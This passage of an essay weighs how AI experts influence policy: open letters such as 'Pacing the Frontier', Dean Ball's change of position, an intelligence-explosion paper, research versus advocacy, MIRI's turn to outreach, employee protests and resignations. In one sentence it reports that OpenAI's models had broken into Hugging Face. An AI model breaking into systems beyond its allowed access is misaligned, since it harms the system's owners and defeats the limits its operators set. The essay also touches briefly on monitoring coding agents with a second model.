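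Another reply is that a petition isn't an attempt to win an argument. One of Coyne's readers commented that petitions tell administrators what the signatories want done, without asking them to agree with a philosophical view. Callard faced a similar objection in 2020, when she opposed a petition asking the New York Times not to publish a blogger's real name. Her critics said that the newspaper was exercising power and had offered no argument to answer. One of them said that Plato would not have thought it unreasonable to pay a fruit seller in the marketplace. Callard maintained that if you disagree with what someone plans to do, the rational response is to argue with them. But she admitted that she couldn't adequately explain the difference between persuading people that an action is right and giving them an incentive to take it.

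The reply from testimony works for claims of fact, within limits. A minister can't check whether AI companies are close to automating their own research, so she can reasonably rely on a thousand people who work there. Callard's complaint still holds between researchers, who can read each other's experiments and learn nothing about them from a list of names. It also holds when people sign outside their field. The law professor signs only on subjects he works on, and complained that some colleagues treat an academic post as a qualification for everything. The historian Dave Garrow said that a few names appear on virtually every letter, which made him think those people would sign almost anything.

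When experts sign a demand, their signatures are expert testimony only on the facts it relies on. A hundred computer scientists have no special authority on how much risk is worth taking for faster medical progress. Their signatures can still carry political weight, because in a democracy it matters how many people want something and who they are. The Future of Life Institute clearly understood this when it celebrated that Steve Bannon and Susan Rice had signed the same statement, since politicians could see a possible coalition in their agreement. But an expert who signs a demand as a citizen usually signs with a job title, and readers may then extend the expert's authority on the facts to the demand itself.

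The employees' letter partly avoids this problem. Its signatories work for the companies that any pacing would slow down, so their willingness to be slowed is relevant to the decision, and only they could have expressed it.

### Dean Ball's two decisions

Dean Ball attacked the Superintelligence Statement in October 2025 and signed *Pacing the Frontier* nine months later. He is not a technical researcher, and he disagreed with the 2025 text rather than agreeing with it and declining to sign. But he explained his position both times, so the two explanations can be compared to see what changed.

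In 2025 Ball was an analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Before that he had been an AI adviser at the White House and the main author of America's AI Action Plan, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence: To Ban or Not to Ban?*. He objected to global enforcement and to proving safety in advance, and he told Tegmark that he preferred practical work that improves outcomes incrementally. They also disagreed about what superintelligence would be like, and later appeared on Liron Shapira's programme to debate the statement. In *What if superintelligence is just weak*, a critic of one of Ball's essays took his main reason for not expecting catastrophe to be that even a superintelligence would not be very powerful.

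By July 2026 Ball was Head of Strategic Futures at OpenAI. In a comment on his signature, which Mowshowitz quotes, Ball said he did not know whether or when it might be necessary to slow AI development, but that the world needs a plan for how to do it and that failing to make one would be "negligent."

The change in the text explains much of this. The 2025 statement would have imposed a prohibition first and left others to work out how to implement it. The 2026 letter calls for developing the tools to pace AI and leaves the decision about using them until later, which is much closer to the incremental work Ball had said he wanted. It doesn't require proof of safety, so existing research could continue. He could have signed it without changing any of the views he expressed in October. His earlier worry about a global body with dangerous powers still applies, since such a body could end up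 controlling these tools, but developing them does not create one.

AI systems were also doing much more of the companies' research, and OpenAI's models had just broken into Hugging Face. Ball had opposed California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, then supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025 after reasoning models impressed him, though SB 53 was also milder. He changed his position before he joined OpenAI, which is some evidence that he can move towards regulation without an employer's encouragement.

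The wording of the July 2026 letter seems the most likely main reason Ball signed, because it avoids the features he had objected to. But he had also left the think tank for a company that endorsed the letter, which may have made him more willing to sign. The move also made him eligible, since only employees of frontier companies could sign. Mowshowitz doubted that Ball would have kept silent about an unconditional text in 2025, and suspected that he would have found something else to criticise.

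Like Ball, an OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy signed *Pacing the Frontier* after disliking earlier letters. Viemccoy called it "the first of this sort of letter that I find meaningfully reasonable", because it asks the government for something that the companies cannot do alone. Viemccoy opposes stopping AI development and promised accelerationist followers to fight any permanent pause. This again suggests that what a letter requests affects who signs it more than the general level of alarm does.

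Some people sign texts that they would have written differently. Nate Soares and Mowshowitz both signed the Superintelligence Statement although they wanted stronger language. Soares did so to avoid what he called the narcissism of small differences. A statement that understates your view is presumably easier to sign than one that overstates it, since you can state the rest separately.

### Putting names to an argument

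Experts can also speak together by writing a paper jointly. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton et al., 2023) was an early attempt, and the journal Science published it in May 2024. Seven of its authors were also among the 22 who released *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) on 28 September 2026. The newer paper covers much the same danger as *Pacing the Frontier*, and its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

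Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that squeezes years of AI progress into months or less. They focus on a version that needs no new hardware, in which AI systems take over research and produce better systems, which then do still more research. They estimate that once AI reaches the level of an expert researcher, at running costs like today's, one company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) that OpenAI can generate in a day by the 500,000 or so that a model uses on a day's research work. This gives 20 million, and they allow for a tenfold error in either direction.

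More researchers will not speed things up if new ideas become harder to find even faster. The authors model this with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, and slows if r is below 1.

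Averaging published estimates from three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's progress at the present pace would take about five weeks.

The paper acknowledges that this calculation is fragile. The calculation assumes full automation, a constant r and no other bottleneck. The central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38. The estimates also come from years in which computing power was growing fast, which probably makes them too high, while other omissions could make them too low. If experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that an explosion driven by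 software alone could not happen.

The paper contains more than any petition could, and it addresses the complaint about imprecise terms better than any letter has, although it concedes that an intelligence explosion is hard to define precisely. It also goes a long way towards meeting Callard's objection, because its argument would remain if you removed the names, and a critic could dispute the value of r without collecting signatures.

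The paper only partly resolves the worry about technical experts' competence in policy. Its authors include economists, lawyers and policy researchers as well as computer scientists, so the group knows more about government than a group of engineers would. They say policymakers should find out how far companies have automated research, develop ways to constrain an explosion, and prepare for its effects. For most of the specific measures, including limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, they say only that policymakers "should consider" them. They don't call for a ban, so they don't need to explain how to lift one, and they warn that a government could abuse such powers to slow every company except one it favours. But each author's name is on the whole paper, including Hinton's on the section about war games and Clark's on the equations, so readers cannot tell which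 parts each author would vouch for.

Not every account kept the softer wording. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from the research institute where Chan works, lists "setting a speed limit on capabilities growth" among ways to meet an urgent priority. Press coverage gave the names before the argument. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, opened with "some of the world's foremost AI researchers" and soon mentioned the Turing Award winners, though he also reported that the authors think an explosion is far from certain. Most people who heard about the paper probably received it as they would a letter, on the authority of the people behind it.

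Fear of exposure is a bigger obstacle to writing a paper than to signing a petition. The authors wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, but their employers appear beside their names, and nobody could take part anonymously as hundreds did in July. Writing a paper also takes far more time than signing a letter. Pachocki, Clark and Dawn Song had already signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Hinton and Bengio had signed the Superintelligence Statement, so the best-known authors were willing to sign letters. The views of 22 authors, however eminent, do not show what a thousand of their colleagues think.

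## The case for working on mechanisms instead

Other researchers have no strong objection to a letter's wording or to signing it, but think their time would do more good spent on mechanisms, which means working on AI systems and on the technical tools that a rule would need. Their argument is much stronger as career advice than as a reason not to sign.

### The system and the rule

Research on AI systems themselves includes interpretability, the study of how a model's internal activity produces its answers, and alignment training, which is meant to make a model reliably do what its developers intend. Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves, for example whether it can break into a computer network. A company can use this work by retraining a model or delaying its release, whether or not the law requires it to.

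Other tools matter only if somebody wants a rule. Suppose the US and China agreed not to train larger models for two years. Each would want proof that the other was complying but would not want to reveal its own secrets. In his March 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith mentions some ideas from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute that might help. Chips could report their location, connect only to approved machines, or provide evidence of what training they have run. Older arms control methods, such as inspections, could also help.

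A simple freeze would be easier than an agreement between the US and China that let development resume once it was safe. Under such an agreement, somebody would have to judge the evidence for each new model, and that evidence would probably include the developer's most valuable methods. An American company can show these methods to an American regulator, but Carlsmith expects the US would assume that an international body with Chinese staff would leak them. Carlsmith thinks AI-assisted verification might solve this problem, but the essay contains no worked-out solution.

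Evaluations are useful for both technical work and regulation. A company can use a hacking test to decide whether to retrain a model, and a government can use the same test to decide which models need a licence.

### Why researchers prefer this work

A rule that nobody can implement achieves very little. Carlsmith gives the example of the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no effective means of verification, so the Soviet Union could run a huge weapons programme for many years despite it. Politicians are already asking for AI agreements that would need effective verification. In September 2026, a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier laboratories to immediately set up a pacing framework that is "independently verifiable by third parties". The laboratories cannot fully comply until somebody works out how third parties could verify it.

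Researchers are also best placed to work this out because of comparative advantage, which depends on what a person gives up by doing a task. It can therefore be best to leave a task to somebody who is worse at it. Suppose a researcher could complete ten useful experiments or give twelve useful briefings to officials in a year, while a campaigner could complete one experiment or give six briefings. For each briefing, the researcher gives up 0.83 of an experiment, while the campaigner gives up only 0.17. The researcher should stick to experiments and leave the briefings to the campaigner, despite being better at both.

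Lisa Thiergart made a similar argument in a footnote to the strategy update that MIRI (2024) published when it turned towards outreach. She agreed with her colleagues that a push on communications and policy could help in the short term, but wrote that in the longer run research was "our greater comparative advantage". She particularly wanted work on safety standards and on how regulators could use metrics scientifically. She expected more from persuading decision-makers at the labs than from new regulation in the next one to three years.

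But a campaigner cannot supply an expert's signature, because officials want the expert's own word. Comparative advantage is therefore a reason for experts to choose research over a career in campaigning, but only a weak reason to avoid signing an occasional letter.

Research also gives faster and clearer feedback than advocacy. An interpretability researcher who thinks one part of a model causes some behaviour can alter that part and see what happens, often within days. A campaigner may wait years for a law and never learn what caused it. In 2025 Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. Several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking. But MIRI (2025) thought it too early to assess the book's impact with confidence, and still wanted to hire someone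 to measure which arguments and types of communication were working. A staff member, commenting on the MIRI (2025) fundraiser, defended funding projects whose benefits can't be traced through a short causal chain.

The contrast is weaker than it looks, because an experiment checks a finding, not its effect on safety. It is about as hard to establish whether a new interpretability method has made a catastrophe less likely as whether an open letter has. Even the findings may get less checking than in other sciences. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field that has built its own channels outside peer review, partly because people who expect human-level AI within two years feel they cannot "be standing around writing", as Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put it.

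Some researchers mainly doubt that advocacy will succeed. In a comment on *Safety researchers should take public stance*, Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that a ban on superintelligence might be nice in theory but was not "remotely politically tractable". He also expected governments to implement one badly, and thought he could do more good through research and by influencing his employer. An Anthropic employee in the same discussion thought that a global moratorium of several decades would probably be much better than the present course, but did not really campaign for one in 2025, preferring to prepare for a push that would follow a serious warning or a change in public opinion.

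Nanda's position also depends on his view that alignment is not so hard that all research on systems like today's is bound to fail. Someone who thought all such research would fail would have little reason to prefer it, however unlikely a ban might be. The case for speaking up also does not depend entirely on getting a ban. A respondent who had written a book in favour of a global stop told Nanda that decision-makers would act somewhat more sensibly if they understood the danger, even if they never agreed to stop.

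The preference for research seems common. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports on interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. They were most excited about interpretability, evaluations that look only at a model's outputs, and governance research. Some said the community's mistakes included advocating an unhelpful pause, though others cited its past neglect of policy. The interviewer did not choose a representative sample, and nobody from MIRI took part. The interviewer also asked which "research direction (or other activity)" would reduce the risk most, which probably encouraged people to name research.

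Technical work may also prepare people to make policy later. During a debate about pausing AI, an OpenAI researcher imagined a safety community that knew more about the newest models than anyone else. When the public eventually demanded regulation, that community could supply competent people to the institutions writing and enforcing the rules. The researcher feared that a community built around activism would drive such people away and produce rules full of loopholes. The researcher presented these as two extremes and did not ask anyone to stop campaigning.

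### Research that finishes too late or goes unused

But the research may not be ready in time. Suppose that reliable control of superintelligence needs twelve more years of work and superintelligence arrives in nine. More researchers will help only if they can save at least three years, and a three-year delay would do just as well. Someone in the same debate said interest in a pause was growing because people had come to expect powerful AI sooner, which made a pause more useful and sufficient technical progress less likely, though they had not decided that such progress was hopeless.

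Research that finishes in time may still go unused. A company that adopts an expensive safety method falls behind rivals that do not, so even a good method may need a law requiring it. Researchers may also have failed to consider the alternatives out of habit. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that people in AI safety usually dismissed the idea of slowing development and then avoided thinking about it. She had no strong view on whether to try slowing it, but thought the natural first guess was "probably".

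A more specific complaint about policy research is that the field already has too much of it. In 2025 the head of a small US advocacy group, which had failed to get funding from most of the main donors, counted the people working on AI governance in the US and found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 to 1. The count was based on organisations' websites and LinkedIn pages and classified people mostly by job title, so a policy analyst counted as a researcher and a communications director as an advocate. Managers and support staff could count partly as each.

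The decimals make the count look more exact than it is. The author made snap judgements about who worked on AI governance and did not publish the list of names, so readers cannot easily check it. The count left out the author's own ten staff, and if all ten were advocates, the ratio would fall to 3.1. It also left out British institutes and the 22 staff of the research group Epoch AI, some of whose work is useful to US policymakers.

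Some researchers also brief officials. To allow for this, the author assumed that they spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and were half as effective at it as full-time advocates. That gives about 180 researchers to 65 advocates, which is still almost 3 to 1. The author had an obvious interest in more money for advocacy, but correcting for these problems would probably not reverse the imbalance.

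It is harder to say whether the imbalance is a mistake. The author compared advocates to carpenters and researchers to surveyors. A surveyor makes every carpenter more productive, but a building site with five surveyors and one carpenter will not produce many houses. Suppose that influence on policy is proportional to the number of researchers multiplied by the number of advocates. An equal split of the 258 people would then be best, and moving 73 researchers into advocacy would raise their combined influence by nearly half. But the count is not evidence that the two groups matter equally. If a 1% increase in researchers did 3.6 times as much good as a 1% increase in advocates, the existing split would already be the best one.

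The count also excludes people who work on technical alignment, so it may be a reason for a policy analyst to become an advocate, but it has no bearing on whether an interpretability researcher should. The author even thought that people who enjoy long hours of solitary reading and writing rarely have the talents of a good advocate, which supports the researchers' argument from comparative advantage.

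### MIRI's move from research to outreach

MIRI is the clearest case of a technical research organisation siding with the advocates. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, which he assumed would also be more moral than humans. He soon decided this was wrong. From 2013 the institute worked mainly on alignment, and in 2017 it began a new programme of engineering-heavy research. Soares wrote in December 2020 that this programme had "largely failed", and in 2023 MIRI prioritised policy and communications over research.

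MIRI's 2024 strategy update gives two main reasons for its decision. First, staff had lost hope that anyone would find technical solutions in time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast for human-level AI was nine years. Second, the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's call for a worldwide moratorium was TIME's most visited page for a week, and Senator Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking attendees how likely they thought doomsday was. MIRI also cited the CAIS Statement as evidence of this change in attitudes, so a letter played some part in its decision.

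These reasons justify less than they seem to. MIRI thought policy efforts were "very unlikely to save us" and chose them because every other plan looked worse. Its pessimism about research also came partly from the failure of its own programme. One commenter on the update guessed that only ten or twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and many of them started from similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem is insoluble. Another commenter, responding to MIRI (2024) on a different forum, predicted that the institute would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research.

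MIRI also gave up less technical work than the phrase "from research to outreach" suggests. It budgeted about $8 million for 2026, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research. Most of the research money was for governance, including how to build tamper-proof ways to verify what people use chips for. MIRI had therefore moved partly into campaigning and partly from one kind of work on mechanisms to another. Even its fallback policy, an "off switch" for dangerous AI projects, would need technical tools as well as legal powers.

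It is not clear how many donors were persuaded. MIRI says it set out to raise $6 million at the end of 2025 and received $3.4 million, including a matching grant. Many things affect how much a fundraiser brings in, and this was MIRI's first in six years.

### What an hour of signing costs

One argument against advocacy is that it takes time away from research, and for an open letter that time is easy to estimate. If reading, considering and signing a letter takes one hour, 200 researchers who sign spend 200 hours in total, which is a tenth of a 2,000-hour research year. The letter is then worth their time if it does at least as much good as a tenth of one researcher's annual work.

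The figures below apply the same method to other cases. The organisers' hours and the loss of influence are made up for illustration.

| Case | Cost in research years |
|---|---|
| 200 researchers sign, one hour each | 0.1 |
| The same letter, with two researchers who each spend three months organising it | 0.6 |
| 1,324 people sign, as for *Pacing the Frontier* by 2 August 2026 | 0.66 |
| One researcher campaigns full time for a year | 1 |
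| 200 researchers sign, and each loses influence worth 1% of a year's work | 2.1 |

A researcher who leaves the laboratory to campaign for a year gives up ten times as much research as all 200 signatories together gave up by signing. She might still be right to leave, but the fact that signing takes little time doesn't support that decision. The arguments about comparative advantage and staffing matter much more here.

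The table also shows how much the result depends on reputation. A loss of 1% each is too small to notice, but across 200 people it adds up to twenty times the value of the hours they spent. If signing makes officials or colleagues more willing to listen, the loss becomes a gain, which may outweigh the time spent. The calculation also treats every hour as equally valuable, although organisers usually want the busiest people. If the signatories' time is worth ten times the average, the hours in the first row are equivalent to a full research year. Even so, time alone is a poor reason for a researcher who agrees with a letter to refuse to sign it.

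### Whether the two compete

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* requests technical tools, which companies and countries need to check on each other, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* newsletter. That request makes it hard to treat letters and technical work as rivals. If the government responds, the letter will lead to more work on mechanisms. Many of its best-known signatories already do such work, including Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, and Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment and risk. John Schulman wrote in a comment on the letter that he would like the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

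Better tools for finding hidden chips could also make an agreement last longer. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months, as people find better algorithms. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in about 27 months, and one with a hundredth in about 53. Every tenfold improvement in finding hidden chips would therefore add a little over two years to the life of an agreement. The estimate ranges from 5 to 14 months, so the gain could be between 17 and 47 months. Algorithms might also improve more slowly during a pause, or faster if AI systems do the research.

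Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, then suggests using the extra time mainly for alignment research, with AI systems doing much of the work because human researchers are scarce and slow. People could also use it to prepare society for advanced AI, strengthen the agreement itself, or enhance human intelligence.

Delay is also risky, because people die each year whom safe superintelligence might have saved, and other catastrophes remain possible. Carlsmith estimates that an individual has about a 0.75% chance of dying each year, and that the yearly chance of a non-AI catastrophe that ends or permanently cripples civilisation is about 0.1%. A simple model assumes that everyone obeys the agreement and that superintelligence would remove both risks. In that model, another year of delay must cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage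 point to be worthwhile. Carlsmith thinks research could easily cut the risk by that much each year for at least a few years.

In this model, the total reduction in risk is the time that campaigning wins multiplied by the rate at which research reduces the risk. If a campaign wins two years and research cuts the risk by one percentage point a year, the risk falls by two points. If either number is zero, the risk doesn't fall at all. This is a good reason for the field to do both, and Carlsmith rejects the view that it should abandon alignment research and work only for a ban. He allows that this view makes more sense for someone who is highly confident that only a ban lasting several decades can save humanity, but he does not think anyone should be so confident.

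One person still cannot spend the same year on both. The best choice may also change as AI systems take over more of the research. Carlsmith calls slowing AI an especially political problem because it depends on the decisions of people and institutions. He thinks automated labour is probably less useful for it than for alignment. If so, human researchers' comparative advantage could shift towards politics, at least for those whom officials trust. That shift has not yet happened for people who check AI systems' safety work, since a mistake there could be disastrous.

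The most serious conflict is over which research a ban should allow. Carlsmith wants any restraint to allow alignment research on advanced models and the computing power that automated researchers would need. According to MIRI's strategy update, Soares and Yudkowsky think humanity should enhance human minds before attempting technical alignment. Carlsmith expects most forms of enhancement to take more than a decade, and doubts that a ban could last that long. A ban designed for Soares and Yudkowsky's plan could therefore stop the alignment research that Carlsmith's depends on.

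## The political routes open to technical experts

If slowing AI depends on the decisions of people and institutions, a researcher who wants to influence those decisions has to choose whom to approach. Researchers sign public letters, advise officials, write assessments for governments, press their own employers, resign with a public warning, or join protests. In each case somebody else makes the decision, so the expert needs to appeal to something that person wants or fears losing.

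| Route | Who can act | What the expert supplies | AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice and testimony | Officials and legislators | Answers to their questions, and proposals they can use | US Senate hearing, July 2023 |
| Official assessment | Governments | An agreed account of the evidence | International AI Safety Report, January 2025 |
| Employee pressure | Company boards and executives | Labour that the company would struggle to replace | OpenAI staff letter, November 2023; "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 |
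| Resignation with a warning | Nobody directly, though politicians may take it up | Inside knowledge, and some proof of sincerity | Jacob Coxon, September 2026 |
| Campaigning and protest | Voters, and politicians who want their votes | Credibility, time and numbers | Stop the AI Race, March 2026 |

### Advice and assessments for governments

Private advice is hard to study because the people who give it rarely publish it. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) credits this "inside game" with results including transparency rules in President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and testing requirements in the EU's AI Act. Some experts joined the government, for example at Britain's AI Security Institute, which evaluates new models. Dean Ball had more influence than most advisers because he was working in the White House when he drafted its AI Action Plan. But policies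 won through advice last only as long as somebody in power supports them. President Trump rescinded Biden's order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its act.

Testimony puts advice on the public record. On 25 July 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei answered a US Senate subcommittee's questions about advanced AI. About six weeks later its two senior members, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, proposed requiring companies to have a licence to develop the most powerful models. Congress never passed the proposal. The witnesses may not have changed either senator's mind, since Sam Altman had already recommended licensing to the same subcommittee in May.

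An official assessment gives many governments the same account of the evidence. After the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Bengio led the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition came out in January 2025. About 100 experts contributed, and 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated people to its advisory panel. The report covers what AI can do and what might go wrong, but recommends no policy. Leaving out recommendations makes it easier for governments that disagree to sponsor a report together, but probably also makes it easier for them not to act on it. Bengio has also signed letters that demand action, so the same person can be both a science arbiter and an issue advocate, in different documents.

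*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a post from July 2026, argues that governments already have enough advice to act on. Its author thinks best practices exist but nobody enforces them, because most AI policymakers do not believe there is a problem. The author counted 40 members of Congress who had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. That number has grown fast but is still small compared with the 535 voting members of Congress.

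### Pressure from a company's own staff

Employees can threaten to leave, which gives them leverage that outside advisers lack. The clearest success came after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed a letter telling the directors to reinstate him and resign. The signatories said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs. Altman returned the same week, and only one of the directors who had dismissed him kept a seat.

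This letter was about who should run the company, and it asked for no limits on AI. It may have weakened a safeguard, because staff with a financial stake in the company overruled the board of a nonprofit whose stated duty was to humanity rather than to investors.

"We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter from February 2026, asked for limits on military use of AI. Anthropic had refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department was pressing Google and OpenAI to allow those uses. Staff of the two companies asked their leaders to "stand together" and keep refusing, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. They wrote that the department was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, and that this "only works if none of us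 know where the others stand", as Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported.

Altman said OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) describes the safeguards OpenAI wanted, such as keeping its models in the cloud rather than inside weapons and having researchers with security clearances track their use. But Altman was already negotiating a contract, according to a report in The Atlantic that Hvylya relayed, and OpenAI announced it hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the controversy.

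On Monday 27 April, more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, demanded that the company reject a proposed deal for classified military work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They wanted Google to refuse all classified work, because otherwise harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) cites a source who said Google signed at four o'clock the same day.

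| Letter | Signatures | Workforce | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2023 | Over 700 | About 770 | Over 90% |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", by March 2026 | Nearly 900 | Nearly 200,000 at Google's parent company and under 10,000 at OpenAI | About 0.4% |
| Google, April 2026 | Over 600 | Nearly 200,000 | About 0.3% |

The shares for 2026 understate support among the staff who build AI models, the group that matters most, because most of Google's staff do not build them. The gap between 2023 and 2026 is still very large. In 2023 OpenAI's directors faced losing nearly all their staff to an employer that had offered to hire them. The signatories in 2026 had no such offer, and Google could have kept operating even if all 600 had left.

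Numbers are only part of the explanation, though. Fortune (2026) reports that in 2018 protests and several resignations led Google to drop Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, though most of the staff stayed. By April 2026 OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to let the military use their models on classified networks, so refusing would have lost Google business without depriving the Pentagon of AI. The February letter had shown employees where their colleagues at the other company stood, but its success depended on whether the executives trusted each other, which staff signatures could not show.

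Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, looked for one person Google could not do without. He organised a petition to Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, which more than 250 DeepMind employees signed, and asked Dean to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic. Dean signed the brief, according to Turner's newsletter, turntrout. Turner recounts in Transformer that he then had lunch with Dean, hoping Dean would threaten to resign if Google signed the contract. He also drafted a framework of limits and oversight for government contracts and had experts in military and surveillance law review it. Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) that Google signed anyway, without evaluating the framework. Dean left in August to found a startup, but nothing public connects his departure to the contract.

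### Resigning to warn the public

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the companies know more about the risks than governments do, and that confidentiality agreements keep current and former staff from speaking freely about what they saw. They said ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

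"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter published in June 2024, asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body. It also asked them to support a culture of open criticism and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed. Because the letter asked only that people be free to speak, researchers could support it whatever they thought governments should do with the information. Neel Nanda, who doubts that a ban on superintelligence is politically possible, signed it. OpenAI had already started releasing former staff from non-disparagement agreements after press reports in May. William Saunders, another signatory, testified to the Senate that September, and California later protected some whistleblowers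 by law.

Some experts still feared speaking out. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who left Google DeepMind in October 2026, told the BBC that in principle she is never allowed to criticise Google, and that colleagues fear for their careers. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the interview, includes Google's reply that it has safe channels for concerns and strict rules against retaliation. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), Liguori resigned over the company's current military contracts, not over "speculative fears of an AI apocalypse". *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (Axios, 2026) reported in August that several other employees had publicly said they resigned over the Pentagon deal.

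Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 over the longer-term danger of AI. Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and said he was leaving the industry altogether. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. Coxon said researchers could see the danger but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He did not think private companies should make this decision alone.

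The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders had already demanded a pause in August, so Coxon did not change his position, but the resignation gave him a new example of "the very people building this technology" admitting that it could threaten humanity.

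Giving up a well-paid job is better evidence of sincerity than signing a letter that one's employer has endorsed. Resigning does not make the person's forecast more accurate, though, and Coxon's posts mostly contained judgements rather than new facts about what the companies had built. A resignation also ends the expert's access, so their knowledge will be out of date within a year or so.

The reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, may have been more informative. He wrote that Coxon was correct, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Hubinger kept his job, so at least one senior researcher could warn the public without resigning. Liguori's account suggests people at Google do not feel able to do the same.

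### The case for modest requests from inside

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that develops safety measures for AI companies. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025), he distinguishes "radicals", who campaign for costly restrictions on AI, from "moderates" like himself. He looks for measures that a company could adopt on a small safety budget, and tries to get companies to increase that budget a little. The post is about how each kind of work affects a person's thinking, and he does not claim to show that moderates have the better strategy.

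Shlegeris's main argument is that moderates have a well-informed audience. He spends much of his time trying to persuade company staff who know the technology and their own firms. They notice when he bluffs and attack any weak step in his argument, so he can look for better evidence or find out that he was wrong. He also makes specific requests, so he can see whether people act on them. Campaigners speak mostly to politicians and members of the public who know little about AI and give it little attention. These listeners reward confidence and good slogans, and rarely catch technical mistakes. Shlegeris finds many radicals sloppy and disconnected from reality, and says they often repeat slogans like soldiers for their side.

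If a researcher asks a company to have a second model check every action its coding agents take, an engineer might reply that this would double the running cost, or that the two models would miss the same attacks. The researcher can then design a cheaper check. Protesters would be unlikely to raise either problem.

Private conversation also lets moderates avoid allying with people whose other views they dislike, and say harsh things only to the people who need to hear them. Shlegeris describes his own choice as partly specialisation, since he enjoys detailed arguments with sceptics. He is excited about many radical projects and can imagine working on one.

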